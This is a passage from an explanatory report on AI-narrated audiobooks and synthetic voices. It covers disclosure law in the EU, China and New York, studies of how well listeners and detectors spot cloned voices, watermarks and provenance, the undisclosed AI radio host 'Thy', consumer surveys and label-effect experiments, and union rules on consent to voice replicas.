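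A publisher that credits a human narrator for a synthetic recording makes a false statement about something buyers use to choose audiobooks. Leaving out the narrator's name is harder to challenge, because someone would have to show that reasonable buyers assume a human narrator when none is named. That assumption may weaken as AI narration becomes more common. States have their own consumer protection laws, many of which let customers sue directly.

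EU consumer law also prohibits misleading statements and omissions about a product's main characteristics. It could therefore apply to an audiobook whose stock voice falls outside the deepfake rule.

Federal action has put some state AI laws in doubt. On December 11, 2025, the day Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's advertising law, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation that the administration considered excessive. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. It also required the Commerce Department to identify state laws that force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

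The order did not repeal either state's statute, and a president cannot do that alone. Congress could override state laws, a federal agency might do so within its legal powers, or a court could strike them down.

New York's law is probably easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a law requiring notices in novels would be. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising to prevent deception. The Court gives stronger protection to books and films, which may help explain why American labelling laws avoid them.

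### One novel and one radio advertisement

Suppose a publisher releases two audiobook versions of a new novel, one read by a stock voice and the other by a licensed replica of a famous actor's voice. It then makes a radio advertisement with each voice.

| Product | European Union | China | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, stock voice | Hidden mark; public notice only if listeners would be deceived | Perceptible label and metadata | No notice |
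| Novel, actor's replica | Hidden mark; light notice if listeners could take it for the actor's own reading | Perceptible label and metadata | No notice |
| Radio advertisement, stock voice | Hidden mark; spoken notice if it counts as a deepfake | Perceptible label and metadata | No notice |
| Radio advertisement, actor's replica | Hidden mark; spoken notice at the start | Perceptible label and metadata | No notice |

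In the EU, the stock-voice novel can be sold without the public notice, either because its narrator resembles no existing person or because the shop page makes clear that the voice is synthetic. The first reason does not apply to the actor's version. The second might, if a credit to "the actor's voice replica" prevents any deception, but the lighter rule would require roughly the same credit, so the publisher has little to gain by arguing that it owes no notice.

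The advertisement is less likely to benefit from the lighter rule, because its purpose is to sell. If the stock voice only announces the title and price, listeners may not care whether a person said it. If it says "I couldn't put this book down", it is posing as a customer and would probably count as a deepfake under the Commission's broad reading. The responsible deployer may be the advertising agency, because under the guidelines a company that orders an advertisement but has no control over how the agency uses AI is not a deployer.

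China treats the two voices alike. The publisher could obtain unlabelled files on request, but it would have to declare them when it put the novel or the advertisement online. The duty to declare covers online publication, so it would not apply to a broadcast sent only over the air.

New York's labelling law requires no notice for any of the four. It doesn't cover the novels because they are not advertisements, or the advertisements because they contain only sound. The actor's replica would be exempt even in a video, because viewers could identify the actor.

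### Should fiction be exempt?

There is a good case for treating fiction differently in disclosure rules. Listeners know that a ghost who narrates a novel is invented. Filmmakers have used artificial sounds and images for a century without interrupting the story to point them out, and a government that dictates words inside a work of art interferes with the artist's freedom. A reminder every half hour in a ten-hour novel would also annoy people who knew when they bought it that the narrator was synthetic.

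A listener who knows that Odysseus never met a Cyclops can still be wrong about whether Michael Caine read the scene aloud. The Commission's guidelines make a similar distinction between whether what a recording depicts is true and whether the way it was made is authentic. The fictional nature of the story excuses only falsehoods about what the recording depicts.

The objection to interruptions therefore justifies keeping notices out of the middle of a novel, but it is a weak reason to omit them altogether. The EU's lighter rule is about right for replicas, though its deepfake test leaves it unclear whether stock voices are covered. A better rule for audiobooks would require a notice for any synthetic narrator, on the sales page and in the opening credits. ACX already requires those credits to name the narrator aloud, so adding "an AI voice" would take about a second.

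## How are missing or false labels caught?

A false narrator credit stays on the page until somebody notices it. A listener may hear that the voice is synthetic, software may detect it in the sound, or a hidden mark in the file may reveal it. In the best-known cases, people who work in audio reported the problem.

### What listeners can hear

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how well people recognise clones of 220 American speakers made with ElevenLabs' instant service. In one test, 300 listeners heard single clips, half of them synthetic, and decided whether each voice was real. In another, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said it was the same person about 80 percent of the time.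 The speakers were presumably strangers to them, and a fan who has listened to a narrator for a hundred hours might be harder to fool.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested both clones and generic voices, which ElevenLabs' software creates without copying a particular person. The generic voices are more like an audiobook platform's stock voices than the clones are. Fifty British listeners heard the generic voices mixed with human recordings, and another fifty heard clones mixed with the same recordings. Each voice spoke one sentence.

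In a much larger study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) used an online game to collect 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players, who heard human speech and the output of 138 synthesis systems. Someone guessing at random in any of these experiments would be right about half the time.

| Experiment | Listeners | Human voices judged correctly | Synthetic voices judged correctly |
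|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues: clones | 300 | 67.4% | 60.8% |
| Lavan and colleagues: generic voices | 50 | 81% | 59% |
| Lavan and colleagues: clones | 50 | 62% | 42% |
| Müller and Choong: 138 systems | 1,768 | 64.1% | 71.2% |

Listeners could often tell generic voices from human ones, but they judged cloned voices to be human almost as often as real ones. An undisclosed replica is therefore more likely to escape notice than an undisclosed stock voice. This difference may not last, because the generic voices date from 2024. In the online game, players caught only 61.3 percent of the clips from commercial services.

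Listeners judged the same human recordings differently depending on the alternatives: 81 percent thought they sounded human when the alternatives were generic voices, but only 62 percent did when the alternatives were clones. People seem to trust real voices less when the fakes are good. Müller and Choong found a similar change over time. Accuracy on synthetic speech had barely changed since a 2021 version of their game, but accuracy on human speech had fallen from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. The two games used different clips, which may explain part of the drop.

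If listeners are becoming more suspicious, they will also accuse more human narrators of being AI. A shop that relies on customers' reports, as Libro.fm partly does, would need to check each report before adding an AI tag.

Practice doesn't seem to help much. Players of the online game scored 67 percent in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 scored 71 percent, but the difference may be due to weaker players giving up earlier. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices without improving their answers. Participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) heard recordings of scam calls and did worse, classifying an average of six out of 16 correctly.

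### From five seconds to ten hours

These results are hard to apply to audiobooks. The clips in the Barrington experiment lasted about five seconds on average, and people did somewhat better on longer ones. Someone listening to a ten-hour book has time to notice that every question ends on the same note, or that a character's accent has changed since chapter two.

However, listeners seem to find scripted speech, such as an audiobook, harder to judge than spontaneous speech. Barrington and colleagues played a further set of clips to 30 people, whose median accuracy was 76.7 percent for spontaneous speech and 56.7 percent for speech read from a script, though the test was too small to separate the effect of scripting from the effect of length. Professional narrators read from a script and editors remove their stumbles, so a good human recording contains few of the "ums" that might mark it as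 human.

Participants in most of these experiments also knew that some voices were synthetic and were listening for them. Someone who plays an audiobook while driving has no such warning, and may become suspicious only after paying for the book and listening for several hours.

In 2024 the audiobook company Storytel reported that nine out of ten listeners "could not tell which narration was human" when it tested the synthetic voices in its voice switcher, according to ArtsHub's *From cloning romance authors to YouTube piracy, AI is transforming audiobooks*. Storytel was promoting the feature, so the figure is weaker evidence than an independent experiment would be. It is also unclear what the figure counts. Listeners guessing between two recordings would pick the human about half the time, so the nine in ten may include many who said they weren't sure.

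### How a detector decides

A detector is a program that scores how likely a recording is to be synthetic. It first measures features of the sound, such as the energy at each frequency from moment to moment. Engineers design some of these measurements by hand, and others come from large models that have learned the patterns of real speech. King finds that the best detectors in recent competitions combine several kinds of measurements. A classifier trained on human and synthetic speech then converts the measurements into a score.

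The user chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every recording that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more synthetic voices but also wrongly flags more human ones. Researchers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of human recordings wrongly flagged equals the share of synthetic recordings missed. A rate of zero means the detector makes no errors at that threshold, and a rate of 50 percent is no better than chance.

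A detector can learn accidental differences between the human and synthetic recordings it is trained on. In some widely used training collections, the human recordings had longer silences at the beginning and end, so a program could score well by measuring silence. Even a detector that learns real flaws in synthetic speech may miss speech from a new voice generator that doesn't have those flaws. Some researchers therefore try to teach detectors what human speech is like and to treat everything else as suspicious. King concludes that every detector will still label some genuine speech as fake.

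### New voices, compressed files and small edits

*VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight existing detectors on speech from ten recent systems, including Qwen3-TTS. The best detector had an equal error rate of 28.98 percent, and five of the eight performed close to chance or worse.

The detector that ran alongside the online listening game did far better, with 94.5 percent accuracy. But it was trained on a mix of public and private recordings, and most of the game's synthetic clips came from public collections, so its training data may have included similar voices. Its accuracy fell to 83.7 percent on clips from systems that work like a language model, which is now the leading design. A platform considering a detector should therefore ask how well it performs on voices released after it was trained.

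Compression can also hide the traces that detectors look for, because it discards detail that people barely hear. In *Multi-Task Transformer for Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection via Formant Modeling* (2026), one detector's equal error rate rose from 4.41 percent on clean files to between 21.8 and 40.9 percent on compressed ones, with MP3 the worst. But *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that another detector's error rate barely changed under moderate compression, from 8.28 percent on the original files to about 8 percent at 48 kilobits per second. It rose to 25.13 percent only at 12 kilobits per second, which is very low quality.

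Audiobook shops normally use much higher quality than that. They also receive the publisher's file before compressing it for customers, so a shop can run its detector on the best available copy. A journalist or a suspicious customer has only the compressed version.

Recordings that mix human and synthetic speech are harder to judge. For *PartialEdit*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used AI editing tools to replace one word, or occasionally two, in recorded sentences. A detector trained on an older collection of partly synthetic speech had an equal error rate of 2.55 percent on that collection and 23.72 percent on the new edits. After training on both collections, its rate on the new edits was 2.61 percent. Detectors can therefore learn to catch a new editing technique, but only after somebody has collected examples of it.

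It isn't clear that a shop should try to catch every such edit. If a narrator mispronounces a village's name and the publisher fixes it with two seconds of synthetic speech, few listeners would feel deceived, but a sensitive detector could flag the book. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Partially Edited Audio* that whether an edit counts as fake depends on disclosure, consent and what the listener relies on, and that a detector cannot observe any of these in the sound. Similarly, correctly detecting that Michael Caine's *Odyssey* was synthetic would not show whether Caine had agreed to it or whether the shop had labelled it.

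### Scanning 750,000 books

A detector with a low error rate can still wrongly flag thousands of human recordings when a platform runs it on a large catalogue. Suppose a shop sells 750,000 audiobooks as human recordings, but 1 percent of them, or 7,500, are synthetic. Its detector catches 90 percent of the synthetic books and wrongly flags 1 percent of the human ones, which would be excellent by current standards.

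| | Books | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly synthetic | 7,500 | 6,750 |
| Read by a human | 742,500 | 7,425 |
| Total | 750,000 | 14,175 |

The detector would wrongly flag 7,425 human recordings, and slightly more than half of its flags would be false. The best detector in the VoxENES test would wrongly flag about 215,000 if set so that its false-alarm and miss rates were equal. To cut that to about 740, the shop would need a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, and the stricter threshold would let more synthetic books through.

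The number of narrators affected would be smaller than 7,425, because many have recorded more than one book. But those who have recorded the most books would run the greatest risk. If the errors were independent, someone with 100 audiobooks would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false accusation. In practice, a detector that wrongly flags one recording of a voice will probably wrongly flag others, so a few narrators might have most of their work flagged.

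The calculation also assumes one result per book. The VoxENES detectors classified clips of up to four seconds, and a ten-hour book contains 9,000 four-second clips. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate per clip, an entirely human recording would produce about 90 false alarms. The shop would have to decide how many alarms justify flagging the whole book, and test that rule on full-length recordings.

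A shop could reasonably use a detector to decide which books to investigate, but not to remove books or change their credits automatically. Human reviewers might clear some of the narrators who were wrongly flagged, but the evidence is mixed, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026). One study it reviews found that people and detectors tend to fail on the same kinds of fakes, while another found that people recognised genuine speech more reliably than several detectors did. It would be better to ask the narrator for the unedited recording, including coughs and repeated lines. That can be faked too, but doing so takes more effort than entering a false name on a form.

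### What hidden marks prove

An audio watermark is a deliberate trace of synthesis, unlike the accidental ones that detectors look for. The voice generator adds a pattern that people can't hear, and matching software looks for it later. If the software finds the pattern, the audio very probably came from a tool that uses that watermark. If it finds nothing, the recording may be human, may come from a tool that adds no watermark, or may have lost its watermark. The EU's requirement to mark synthetic audio should make tools without watermarks rarer, but Barrington and colleagues warn that people who want to deceive will move to services that don't comply.

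Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, measured how often software could still detect watermarks after recordings were processed. The software was set to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of unmarked recordings. It detected the watermarks of two established systems in 100 percent of files after MP3 compression, but in only about 1 percent or fewer in the hardest conditions, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. The most broadly robust of Juvela's own designs was detected in 87 to 97 percent of files after MP3 compression and in about 22 percent in the hardest test.

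A watermark should survive an audiobook's normal distribution, and it could reveal a missing or false label when the publisher was careless or misinformed. It is much less effective against someone determined to hide a recording's origin.

Signed provenance data is attached to the file and records who made the recording and how. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft helped found.

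In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft explain that a valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but does not prove that the record is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) is more critical, noting that the standard lets some parts of a file change without invalidating the signature.

If a publisher signs a record with the credit "read by Jane Smith" and attaches it to a synthetic recording, the signature will be valid even though the credit is false. The signature could still help Smith or a regulator prove later who made the claim. Some websites also remove these records when users upload files.

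Signed records might be more useful to human narrators than to people trying to detect synthetic narration. Young and colleagues argue that a signature on the original recording is the only trustworthy defence against a claim that real audio is fake. But they find that ordinary offline recording equipment cannot provide high confidence, because its owner could tamper with the record before signing it. Until manufacturers build secure hardware into recorders, a narrator working in a home studio will find it difficult to prove with a signature alone that a person was speaking.

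### Who finds the false credits

Audiobook platforms leave much of the checking to rights holders, publishers and customers. Audible banned outside AI narration, but Publishers Weekly's *AI influence on audiobooks grows as does controversy* (2022) reports that narrators and others had found synthetic recordings on the site and publicly challenged the company about them. Narrators are well placed to catch these recordings because they know how a person breathes through a long sentence, often know who else is working, and stand to lose jobs to software. But they can check only a tiny part of a large catalogue, and synthetic voices are harder to recognise now than they were in 2022.

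In Australia, an undisclosed synthetic voice hosted a radio programme for six months. *Workdays with Thy* was a four-hour weekday hip-hop show on CADA, a music station owned by the broadcaster ARN Media. The programme's page on CADA's website had a picture of Thy, the host. ARN had used ElevenLabs' software to create Thy's voice as a replica of the voice of an employee in its finance department.

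Stephanie Coombes, who writes the radio newsletter The Carpet, publicly questioned whether Thy was real. Sam Buckingham-Jones of the *Australian Financial Review* then got the story confirmed in 2025. In *Radio’s Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed*, Coombes wrote that the truth was not easy to establish, that she knew of other news organisations that had looked into Thy, and that ARN had done a good job of obscuring it.

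ElevenLabs describes Thy as "built on consent" and as part of a wider test of synthetic voices in radio. The employee's consent protected them from unauthorised copying, but it did not inform the audience that Thy's voice was synthetic.

CADA gained 14,000 listeners in Sydney during the trial, mostly aged 18 to 24, in a ratings period that ended before the news broke, according to WorldDAB's *CADA tops DAB+ listening in Sydney* (2025). The figures cover the whole station, so they don't show that people liked Thy, but they do suggest that a broadcaster can't count on ratings to fall when listeners notice a synthetic host.

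No labelling rule applied to ARN. The Australian Communications and Media Authority, which regulates broadcasting, said at the time that it had no specific restrictions on AI in broadcast content and that stations did not have to disclose its use.

American regulators have imposed heavy fines over telephone calls that used a synthetic voice. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary election. According to Barrington and colleagues, the Federal Communications Commission fined Steven Kramer, the political consultant responsible, $6 million and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, $1 million. The commission acted under its rules on caller identification, so the case gives little indication of how a regulator would treat a missing label on an audiobook.

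Authorities have had little time to impose penalties under media labelling laws, and they will need a way to find violations that nobody has complained about.

Random audits would be a practical way to start. If 1 percent of a shop's human credits were false, a random sample of 300 books would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The shop or regulator could ask each publisher in the sample for the narrator's contract and part of the raw recording. This would cost far less than investigating 14,175 flagged books and, unlike complaints and newspaper stories, would give an estimate of how common false credits are.

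## Do labels change what listeners think and buy?

In several experiments, people thought a little less of a recording when it was labelled as AI, even though the sound was the same. The effect on what they buy is less clear, because most of the evidence comes from surveys, where people often describe AI voices less favourably than they do after hearing one.

### What people tell pollsters

The Audio Publishers Association (APA), the American audiobook trade body, has recorded a fall in the share of people willing to try AI narration, from 77 percent in 2023 to 70 percent in 2025 (Publishers Weekly, *Audiobook Sales Rose 13% in 2024, to $2.2 Billion*, 2025) and 61 percent in 2026 (Price, *Audio Publishers Association Reports Audiobook Sales Jump 9% to $2.43 Billion*, 2026). Only 16 percent of audiobook listeners had heard an AI-voiced book, though some of the others may have heard one without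 realising. Most respondents were therefore judging AI narration by its reputation or by synthetic voices they had heard elsewhere.

Other surveys in 2026 asked related questions. The market research company NielsenIQ surveyed listeners in 11 countries for Audible's *The Future of Listening* (2026). The podcast industry's trade association asked Americans about AI hosts, as reported in Sounds Profitable's *30% of Podcast Consumers Have Used AI to Discover Podcasts* (2026). Spoken, a company that sells AI audiobooks, commissioned a study from Edison Research, which also conducts the APA's survey.

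| Survey | Respondents | Question | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA survey, February | 1,706 spoken-word listeners, including 1,020 who had ever heard an audiobook | Willing to try AI-narrated audiobooks? | 61% |
| Spoken, May | About 1,000 American fiction audiobook listeners | Likely to listen to an AI audiobook? | 31% |
| Audible, published in October | 18,000 listeners in 11 countries | Open to listening to or trying AI narration? | 50% |
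| Sounds Profitable, published in November | 5,473 American adults | Are AI-generated podcast hosts acceptable? | 22% |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between Edison's two results. Someone can be willing to try an AI audiobook without thinking they are likely to. The samples also differed, but twice as many people said they were willing as said they were likely.

The sponsors' interests explain less of the difference. Audible sells AI narration, yet its figure is lower than that of the APA, which counts Audible among its members. Audible's results ranged from 42 percent in Germany to 66 percent in Japan, and the company did not publish a separate figure for the United States. Dupuy (2026), in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*, takes the survey as a sign that resistance to AI narration is eroding, but cautions that being open to it is not the same as buying it.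 However, a single survey cannot show a trend, and the APA's three surveys suggest that resistance is growing.

The podcast question is the least comparable because it measured what people find acceptable, not what they would listen to, and because a podcast host speaks as themselves while a narrator reads someone else's words. In response, 51 percent called AI hosts unacceptable. Acceptance was higher among monthly podcast listeners (29 percent) than among people who have never listened to podcasts (11 percent).

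### The label and the sound

A listener who dislikes an AI audiobook may dislike the voice itself or the idea that a machine produced it. Researchers can isolate the effect of the idea by playing the same recording under different labels, and the effect of the voice by comparing human and synthetic recordings without telling listeners which is which.

For *The label effect in speech perception*, Kipp, Hanenberg and colleagues played 200 people short excerpts from novels, read by humans and by ElevenLabs voices, and gave some recordings a false label. Listeners preferred the human voices to the synthetic ones, and they preferred recordings labelled "human" to those labelled "AI-generated". AI voices falsely labelled "human" scored higher than human voices falsely labelled "AI-generated", so the label mattered more than the voice in this experiment.

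In a Vienna experiment, 500 audiobook listeners each heard four one-minute excerpts, either from professional recordings or in ElevenLabs versions (Ahrens-Schwabe and Kosch, 2025, *AI Voices and The Audiobook*). The researchers told some listeners that the voice was AI and told the others nothing. *Who cares about artificial intelligence?* (Ahrens-Schwabe, Kosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that ratings of the human and synthetic voices barely differed, whether listeners expected a human or an AI narrator. The researchers conclude that AI voices are currently "a viable substitute" from the listener's point of view. However, the excerpts lasted only a minute, and an audiobook can run for ten hours.

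The two results may differ because participants had different comparisons in mind. Nobody in Vienna saw a "human" label, whereas Kipp and colleagues used both labels. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles that supports this explanation. People found the same human-written profiles less trustworthy with an AI label, but only when they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI writing. Audiobook shops also mix human and AI work, so a label may matter more while customers browse than after they start a book.

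Research on music gives a better idea of how large the effect is. *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* (Wu and Holmes, 2026) describes an experiment in which 300 people heard eight instrumental clips, half by human composers and half by software, with "Human" or "AI" labels that were often false. Listeners imagined a story for 57 percent of the clips labelled human and 50 percent of those labelled AI. They rated how engaging their stories were on a six-point scale, at 3.42 for clips labelled human and 3.23 for those labelled AI, a small gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Whether a person or software had actually composed the music made no clear difference. The label seems to have changed the experience of listening as well as how people judged the music afterwards, which matters for novels because they depend on the listener's imagination.

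The effect also depends on what people expect from a genre. In one experiment described in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, an AI label made people like human-sounding classical music less but had no consistent effect on electronic music. Hedrih (2025) reports in *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias* that a study in Singapore found AI-generated pop songs aroused more happiness, interest and awe when listeners knew they were AI than when the songs carried a human label. Audiobook listeners have long expected a human performance, so they may react more like the classical listeners.

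One small study of speech is too ambiguous to show whether labels affect listeners. Hebbel-Seeger (2026), in *Voices of Authority?!*, played the same AI-generated podcast to 60 people and told only some of them how it was made. Those who knew reportedly felt less need to check its facts, but according to the rating scale printed with the results, they felt more.

Some listeners also respond to the sound alone. In an experiment with 75 people, described in the Max Planck Society's *How attractive do AI voices sound?*, synthetic voices often passed for human but were less attractive on average. Better software might make them more attractive, but a label would not.

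### What people do after they find out

Radio Ink's *Study* (2026) describes an experiment by the research company Crowd React Media with 1,326 weekly radio listeners. Half heard two short scripts read by a professional voice actor, and half heard AI versions. The listeners first gave their opinion without knowing how the voice was made. On the first script, 60 percent of those who heard the human version liked it, compared with 61 percent for the AI version.

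The researchers then told each group which voice it had heard. Of those who had heard the actor, 48 percent felt more favourable about the clip and 4 percent felt less favourable, compared with 25 percent and 20 percent of those who had heard the AI. Disclosure therefore helped the human recording a great deal and did little harm overall to the synthetic one. Some of the approval for the actor may have been politeness, since few people will tell a researcher that they like a recording less because a person made it.

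Spoken's study also asked about buying. According to SSRS's *Surprise, Many People Prefer AI Audiobooks, New Study Finds*, 1,005 fiction listeners heard excerpts of either an AI or a human production without knowing which. The AI version was rated higher on overall favourability, at 61 percent to 53 percent. But it used a different voice for each character, while the human version had a single narrator, so the result may reflect a preference for a full cast. The human narrator did better in passages without several characters.

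Among listeners who heard the AI voices, 46 percent said they would buy such an audiobook after learning that the voices were AI, compared with 49 percent of those who heard the human. Spoken calls these figures "statistically comparable" and sees no commercial barrier to AI narration. RAIN News, an audio trade publication, was sceptical of the phrase, but it is defensible for groups of about 500 people. However, groups of that size could easily miss a human lead of nine percentage points, so Spoken's conclusion about a commercial barrier is not defensible. The study also reports no purchase figure from before the reveal, so it cannot show how many buyers were put off by learning that the voices were AI.

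In the same study, 31 percent of listeners said at the start that they would probably listen to an AI audiobook. After hearing a sample, 65 percent said they would probably listen to one made with Spoken's product. Part of the increase may come from asking about a named product instead of AI audiobooks in general.

*Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) compared human and AI-generated songs with and without disclosure. Listeners were more inclined to replay the AI songs, but disclosure reduced both that inclination and the amount they would pay. The effect came mainly from pop listeners. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, disclosure did not lower ratings of electronic dance music.

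A label may also affect recommendations, which sell many books. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) describes experiments in which 88 percent of people preferred human-made music in principle. Within a minute of listening, they rated a song labeled as AI as highly as the same song labeled as human, but were still 15 to 25 percent less willing to endorse it. The effect did not appear with poetry, so it may not extend to novels.

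The best evidence would come from listeners choosing between a human and a synthetic version of the same book. Storytel's voice switcher offers this choice. Berglund (2025), in *Machines telling stories*, presented early work on a study with Sarah Hedman-Dybeck that combines logs of these listening sessions with surveys of the same people. The study could show whether people who object to AI voices in a survey avoid them in practice. ElevenLabs, which supplies the voices, reports that nine in ten Storytel customers sometimes abandon a book because of its narrator, but does not report how many choose a synthetic voice instead.

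### If buyers cannot tell the difference

The economic case for labels resembles George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars. Suppose customers would pay $15 for a human reading of a novel and $5 for a synthetic one. If half the novels in a shop are synthetic and nobody can tell which, a sensible customer will pay no more than about $10 for any of them. A publisher that needs $12 a copy to cover the cost of a human narrator will stop hiring one. More of the catalogue then becomes synthetic, and the price customers will pay falls towards $5. Eventually, people who would have paid $15 for a human reading cannot find one. An honest label prevents this by letting the two products sell at different prices.

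The argument works only if buyers value narration more when they know it is human, and have no other way of finding human narration. The experiments give some support for the first condition, though the Vienna result suggests the difference in value may be small. The second is only partly true. In Audible's survey, 65 percent of listeners said they looked for more books read by a narrator they liked. A famous narrator's name therefore already works as a label, as long as the credit is true. A newcomer has no such reputation and would lose more from customers' suspicion.

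Audiobook sales do not yet show whether labels change what listeners buy. Sales grew by 9 percent in 2025, but AI narration brought in only 0.03 percent of revenue, too little to put many buyers off audiobooks as a whole.

Books with AI-written text provide a larger test, and they still sell. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used detection software to estimate how much of each book's text came from AI. Books with an estimated AI share above a quarter made up 20 percent of titles but 12.1 percent of sales, and 10 percent of the best-selling 5 percent of titles. Buyers appear to avoid some of these books even without a reliable label, perhaps because of reviews, samples or the author's name.

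Readers don't avoid every book that reviewers suspect is AI-written. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examined bestsellers with critical reviews and found that the 20 suspected books ranked no worse than the 51 others. One of the 20 ranked second in its category with an average of 4.1 stars, although reviewers accused it of being AI-written in half of its 18 most helpful critical reviews. The comparison leaves out any books that suspicion kept off the bestseller lists.

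More choice can also make up for lower average quality. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) finds that new book releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. But it estimates that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value buyers receive beyond what they pay, by 7 percent in 2025.

The prediction that unlabelled AI will ruin the whole market therefore has little support so far. Narration could still turn out differently, because a reader can notice bad prose in a sample, while a listener may not be able to tell that a good voice is synthetic. There is better evidence for the more modest argument that some people would pay less if they knew a recording was synthetic, so a seller who hides this gets money that an informed customer would not have spent.

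Labels can make it more profitable to hide the use of a synthetic voice. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI labels on images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. If the same happens in audiobook shops, every honest "Virtual Voice" credit will make customers more confident that the remaining narrators are human. A publisher that falsely credits a human narrator would then benefit from its competitors' honesty, so a labelling rule needs some way of catching publishers who ignore it.

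### Does a label stigmatise useful work?

People with impaired vision were the first to adopt text-to-speech, and their interests have conflicted with those of the audiobook trade before. In 2009 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, blocked the text-to-speech function on Amazon's Kindle 2, arguing that it infringed audiobook rights, according to Scroll.in. Many prominent authors objected to the block because of its effect on accessibility. Lavan and colleagues also point out that people who have lost the ability to speak can use a clone of their own voice.

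TechRadar's *Audible’s AI narration sounds impressive* generally prefers human narrators but accepts AI narration for books that would otherwise have no audio edition. If a label makes people rate the same recording lower, the label could also discourage them from trying these books, and their authors would lose sales because of prejudice.

The Kipp experiment shows that this risk is real, since human readers received lower ratings just because they were mislabeled. But listeners may give a lower rating because they value human performance, which isn't necessarily prejudice. Few people would call an audience irrational for being disappointed that a singer was miming, even though the sound was the same. Listeners who prefer a human performer can act on that preference only if they know whether a person read the book.

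Labels are also likely to do the least harm where AI narration is most useful. Screen reader users already know the voice is synthetic, and someone who wants a book with no human recording has little reason to reject the only audio version. Older participants in the Kipp experiment judged voices labelled AI more favourably than younger ones did, which is encouraging because poor eyesight is more common in old age. An author whose AI-narrated novel competes with human-narrated ones has more to lose, but that author's customers can choose between the two kinds of narration.

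Concealing AI use can also alienate listeners. In the Sounds Profitable survey, 35 percent of people who had encountered AI-generated content said the latest instance surprised them. Among those who were surprised or unsure whether they had expected it, 48 percent felt annoyed or tricked. One participant in the radio experiment thought the station was "lying to listeners" and no longer wanted to listen.

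A label could do less damage if it included a reason. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study of AI-generated news images in which readers responded better when the publisher explained that it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it cited cost or gave no reason. They still trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs. A publisher could try a label such as "Synthetic voice: no human recording of this book exists", provided that was true.

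Another approach is to label the human recordings. The American radio company iHeartMedia already promotes its stations as "Guaranteed Human", and the radio experiment suggests that such a label could raise a recording's appeal. Accessible editions would not have to carry a warning, and publishers would have a reason to use the label even if no law required it. But customers could not tell whether an unlabelled book was synthetic or came from a publisher that had not joined the scheme, so a human label would work better alongside an AI label than in place of one.

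## What counts as a performer's consent to a voice replica?

Listeners can tell from a credit such as "Jane Smith's voice replica" that Smith didn't read the book, but not whether Smith consented to the replica. Performers have long signed contracts that give producers broad rights over their recordings. Since 2023 the performers' union SAG-AFTRA has negotiated rules on when signing a contract also counts as consent to new speech that the performer never recorded.

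A thorough consent clause would have six elements:

- The performer signs it separately from the rest of the contract.
- It describes the intended use in reasonable detail.
- The producer has to ask again for each new project.
- The permission ends on a set date.
- The producer then deletes the replica and the recordings behind it.
- Training a general model on the recordings requires its own permission.

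Training a general voice model needs its own permission because the model learns from thousands of speakers and can produce voices that resemble none of them. A narrator could have complete control over their own replica and still have helped build a stock voice that replaces them. Deleting the recordings afterwards doesn't undo the training, because nobody can reliably remove one speaker's contribution from a trained model.

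### Singers

SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence Agreement* for sound recordings requires a record company to get an artist's consent before releasing a track with a replica of the artist's voice. The consent must be in "a separate writing" and be based on a "reasonably specific description" of the use. The company cannot include it in the royalty contract, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025).

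The company needs new consent for each project, but an album counts as one project, and a single consent can cover a concert series. Artists who have earned at least $7 million in royalties can give blanket consent when they sell professional assets, such as publishing rights, at market value. This exception seems to be based on the assumption that such artists can afford good lawyers.

The remedies are weak if a company skips the consent form. An artist who disputes a release can ask the company to stop distributing the track. If the company promptly makes a good-faith effort to do so, neither the artist nor the union can take the matter further. If it doesn't, an arbitrator can award the artist's actual losses, but only up to the company's net revenue from the track.

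The agreement's consent rule covers only replicas of one identifiable artist. If a company blended the voices of all four members of ABBA into a new singer, the result would count as a synthetic voice, so the rule would not apply. Companies must report recordings with synthetic voices and bargain over some uses of those voices, but these duties expire on December 31, 2026.

### Cartoon characters

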